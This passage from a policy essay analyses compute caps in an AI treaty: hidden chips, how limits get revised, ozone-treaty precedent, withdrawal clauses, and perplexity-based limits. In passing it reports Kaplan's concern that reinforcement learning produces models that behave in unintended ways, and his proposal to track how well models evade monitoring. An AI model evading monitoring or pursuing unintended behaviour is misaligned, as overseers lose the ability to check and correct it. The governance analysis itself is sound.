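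Sales records help, but they aren't enough. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although Epoch AI searched only for large sites.

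These figures may be too pessimistic about small sites, because the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis of public pictures and intelligence agencies may see more. They may also be too optimistic, since no one in the satellite test was trying to hide.

Lowering the cap therefore means searching for sites that were previously too small to matter. A hidden container with 100 H100s at half speed needs nearly eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 23 days to reach 10^23. Searching for such sites is also easiest to justify at the start. If every new chip is tracked under the treaty, the hidden stock can't grow, so the main search happens once, when governments first declare what they have. This favours starting with a low cap and searching for small clusters immediately. Governments that start with a high cap would have to search again for smaller sites each time they lowered it.

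### Who gets to change the number?

Changing the limit is also politically risky because it can make each state less sure that its rival will hold back. In the earlier game between two states, it made sense for a state to hold back only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose each state starts with an estimate of 75%, and every renegotiation carries a 10% chance that the rival will use the argument over the new number as an excuse to race. One renegotiation lowers the estimate to 67.5%, which is just enough for both to hold back. A second lowers it to about 61%, and both states race.

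A change that everybody expects need not do this damage. If a treaty says that the cap falls by two-thirds every January, rivals rely on the schedule, and each January's cut confirms it. A surprise increase after months of lobbying does much more harm, because each government will wonder when the next one is coming.

| Way to revise the limit | What changes it | Who can block a change | Main weakness |
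|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The calendar | No single state | Wrong if progress speeds up or slows down |
| Automatic formula | A measurement of how efficient training has become | No single state, in principle | States hide discoveries that would lower the limit |
| Expert body | A panel's judgement | Nobody if the panel's decision binds, any government with a veto if not | Governments distrust outside experts on security |
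| Unanimous renegotiation | A new agreement | Any member | The old number stays while models improve |

A schedule for lowering the cap can go badly wrong within a few years. If the cap falls threefold a year but efficiency improves eightfold, then after three years the permitted models are as capable as if efficiency had stayed the same and the cap had risen about nineteenfold. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, the cap after three years is eight times stricter than it needed to be.

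An automatic formula would correct for more efficient training by lowering the compute cap. Epoch AI already uses statistics to distinguish gains due to better software from those due to more compute. But the method needs data on the best models, and a government that discovered a more efficient way to train would lower its own cap by reporting it.

Unlike a schedule, renegotiation leaves the old cap in place if governments do nothing. MIRI's thresholds can change "as needed", but the United States and China can each veto the treaty body's decisions. If either government likes the extra capability that an outdated cap permits, it can keep that cap by refusing to discuss a new one. Negotiators could instead make the cap fall on schedule unless both governments agree to stop it, so that either government's veto would protect the stricter limit.

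### The ozone treaty's two doors

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 lets governments change its limits without reopening the whole treaty. Members can tighten the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers by passing an *adjustment*, which binds every member, including those that voted against it. They try to reach consensus first, but a two-thirds vote is enough. The original text also required the countries voting in favor to account for at least half of the members' use of the chemicals, which protected the biggest users. Bringing a new chemical under control requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Expert panels review the science at least every four years.

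The 1987 Montreal Protocol would have halved the use of CFCs, the main chemicals that destroy ozone, by the end of the century. In 1990 members voted to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. These changes didn't make the limit look negotiable, because each one tightened it and zero was a natural place to stop. Industry had also found substitutes, so the cuts became cheaper than governments had feared.

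Negotiators could copy the separation between the two procedures, treating a change to the number as an adjustment and a change to what counts as training as an amendment. But they could not copy the voting rule, because neither Washington nor Beijing would let two-thirds of the world's governments decide how much AI it may train. In practice, an adjustment would need the consent of both.

The ozone procedure is also slow. Members must receive a proposal six months before they vote, and the change normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice of it. During that year, a compute cap would become three to eight times looser, so a twofold margin would be gone before the new limit applied. An adjustment procedure for AI would need a much shorter timetable, a much wider margin, or a scheduled cut that experts could only speed up or slow down.

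### Raising the limit and leaving the treaty

Some governments will sign only if they can see how the restrictions might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should allow states to relax a compute cap. Finke reviewed eight treaties or pairs of related treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defines what success would bring it to an end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

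Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how well they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may be no smaller when that date arrives. A finding by experts that the world is better prepared would track the danger more closely. However, it has little precedent, and a government might reject the experts' view of which risks matter.

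The paper recommends combining the two. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The plan gives sceptical governments a reason to join, but five years is a long time to leave the cap unchanged. At the threefold rate, a model trained at the cap after five years would be as capable as one trained with 243 times as much compute at the start. At the eightfold rate, the factor would be nearly 33,000. The organisation would need the power to propose cuts from the first year, as well as increases at the end.

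An end date also weakens the incentive to comply. In the repeated version of the two-state game, each state holds back from racing because it fears losing its rival's future restraint. In the last year of a treaty that nobody expects to be renewed, a state gains 1 by racing and has no future restraint to lose. Its rival can work this out and may race a year earlier. Finke warns that AI developers who expect the agreement to lapse would spend its final period preparing to expand.

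The Washington treaty, which set the naval limits of the 1920s, ran until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice to leave, so everyone knew when Japan could leave. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and a new arms race followed, though Japan might have left whatever the text said.

Withdrawal clauses cause a different problem, because governments disagree about what counts as a legitimate reason to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise it. If a rival left a compute treaty on equally doubtful grounds and intelligence services saw it starting a training run, other governments would have to decide quickly whether the run was legal.

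Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider building one. That reasoning doesn't cover a member that already has the chips. A company with 100,000 H100s serving customers could switch them all to training on the day the notice expired and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. Notice would calm the other side more if inspectors stayed until the last day and the departing government had to explain what it planned to train.

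### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Governments could avoid constantly revising the limit by applying it to a quantity that already reflects better algorithms, such as *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

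In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements as a first step, although they show competitors where the company stands. Under the proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree not to pass a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

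Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" so that people stay in control. The two principles are that the limits should evolve and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), who quotes both in full in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls them a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

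That is too harsh, since a company that had to prove its safeguards might wait a long time. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A rival government therefore could not yet rely on the proposal.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve too, but found three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

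- Loss misses what a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their abilities at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Developers could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
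- A limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's further concern that companies could use a pause in pre-training to find better training methods.

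### Clearer than FLOP, or vaguer?

Limiting perplexity instead of compute solves part of the problem of a limit that wears out as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm reaches the permitted loss with a third of the compute, the developer has to stop there, and nobody has to renegotiate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a similar point from a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who commented in a personal capacity that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

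But this works only for pre-training. According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all progress in between came from post-training. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost all of that progress. A change in how the models divide up text may have distorted the comparison, but the gap in abilities is far too large to be explained by that change.

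That division also makes companies hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per letter would fix this, but the two sides would still have to agree on the text and keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

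They would also have to measure loss very precisely. Doubling the compute lowers loss by only about 3%, so going from 0.70 to 0.68 takes less than one doubling. An error of 1% in the loss is equivalent to an error of about 20% in the compute. It is also unknown how low loss can go. If the floor is 0.60, moving from 0.70 to 0.68 covers a fifth of the remaining distance, and if it is 0.66, half. MIRI adds that a loss figure means nothing until somebody connects it to real abilities.

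Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways to slow AI. They show how easily a developer could cheat with the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. A developer can manipulate a FLOP count too, but large amounts of hidden computation still require chips, power and cooling, whereas making perplexity worse requires none of these.

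Between rival states, a perplexity limit would be harder to check than a FLOP limit. American analysts can estimate a Chinese training run's compute from the size of the site and how long it operates, but they can't estimate the model's perplexity from satellite pictures. Even inspectors inside the building would need to run the model on secret text and trust that they had been given the real one. Companies that already share auditors could use a perplexity limit sooner than rival states could.

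Governments could still use perplexity to decide when to move a FLOP limit. Each year, inspectors from both sides could train a small standard model with the best approved methods and record how much compute it took to reach the same perplexity. If that fell from 10^21 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the limit would fall by the same factor of 2.5, from 10^24 to 4 × 10^23. Neither government would have to reveal its largest model, and a developer could not skew the result by making its own model look worse. The test would miss any method that a government kept secret. It would also miss gains from reinforcement learning, so inspectors would need a second test of finished models.
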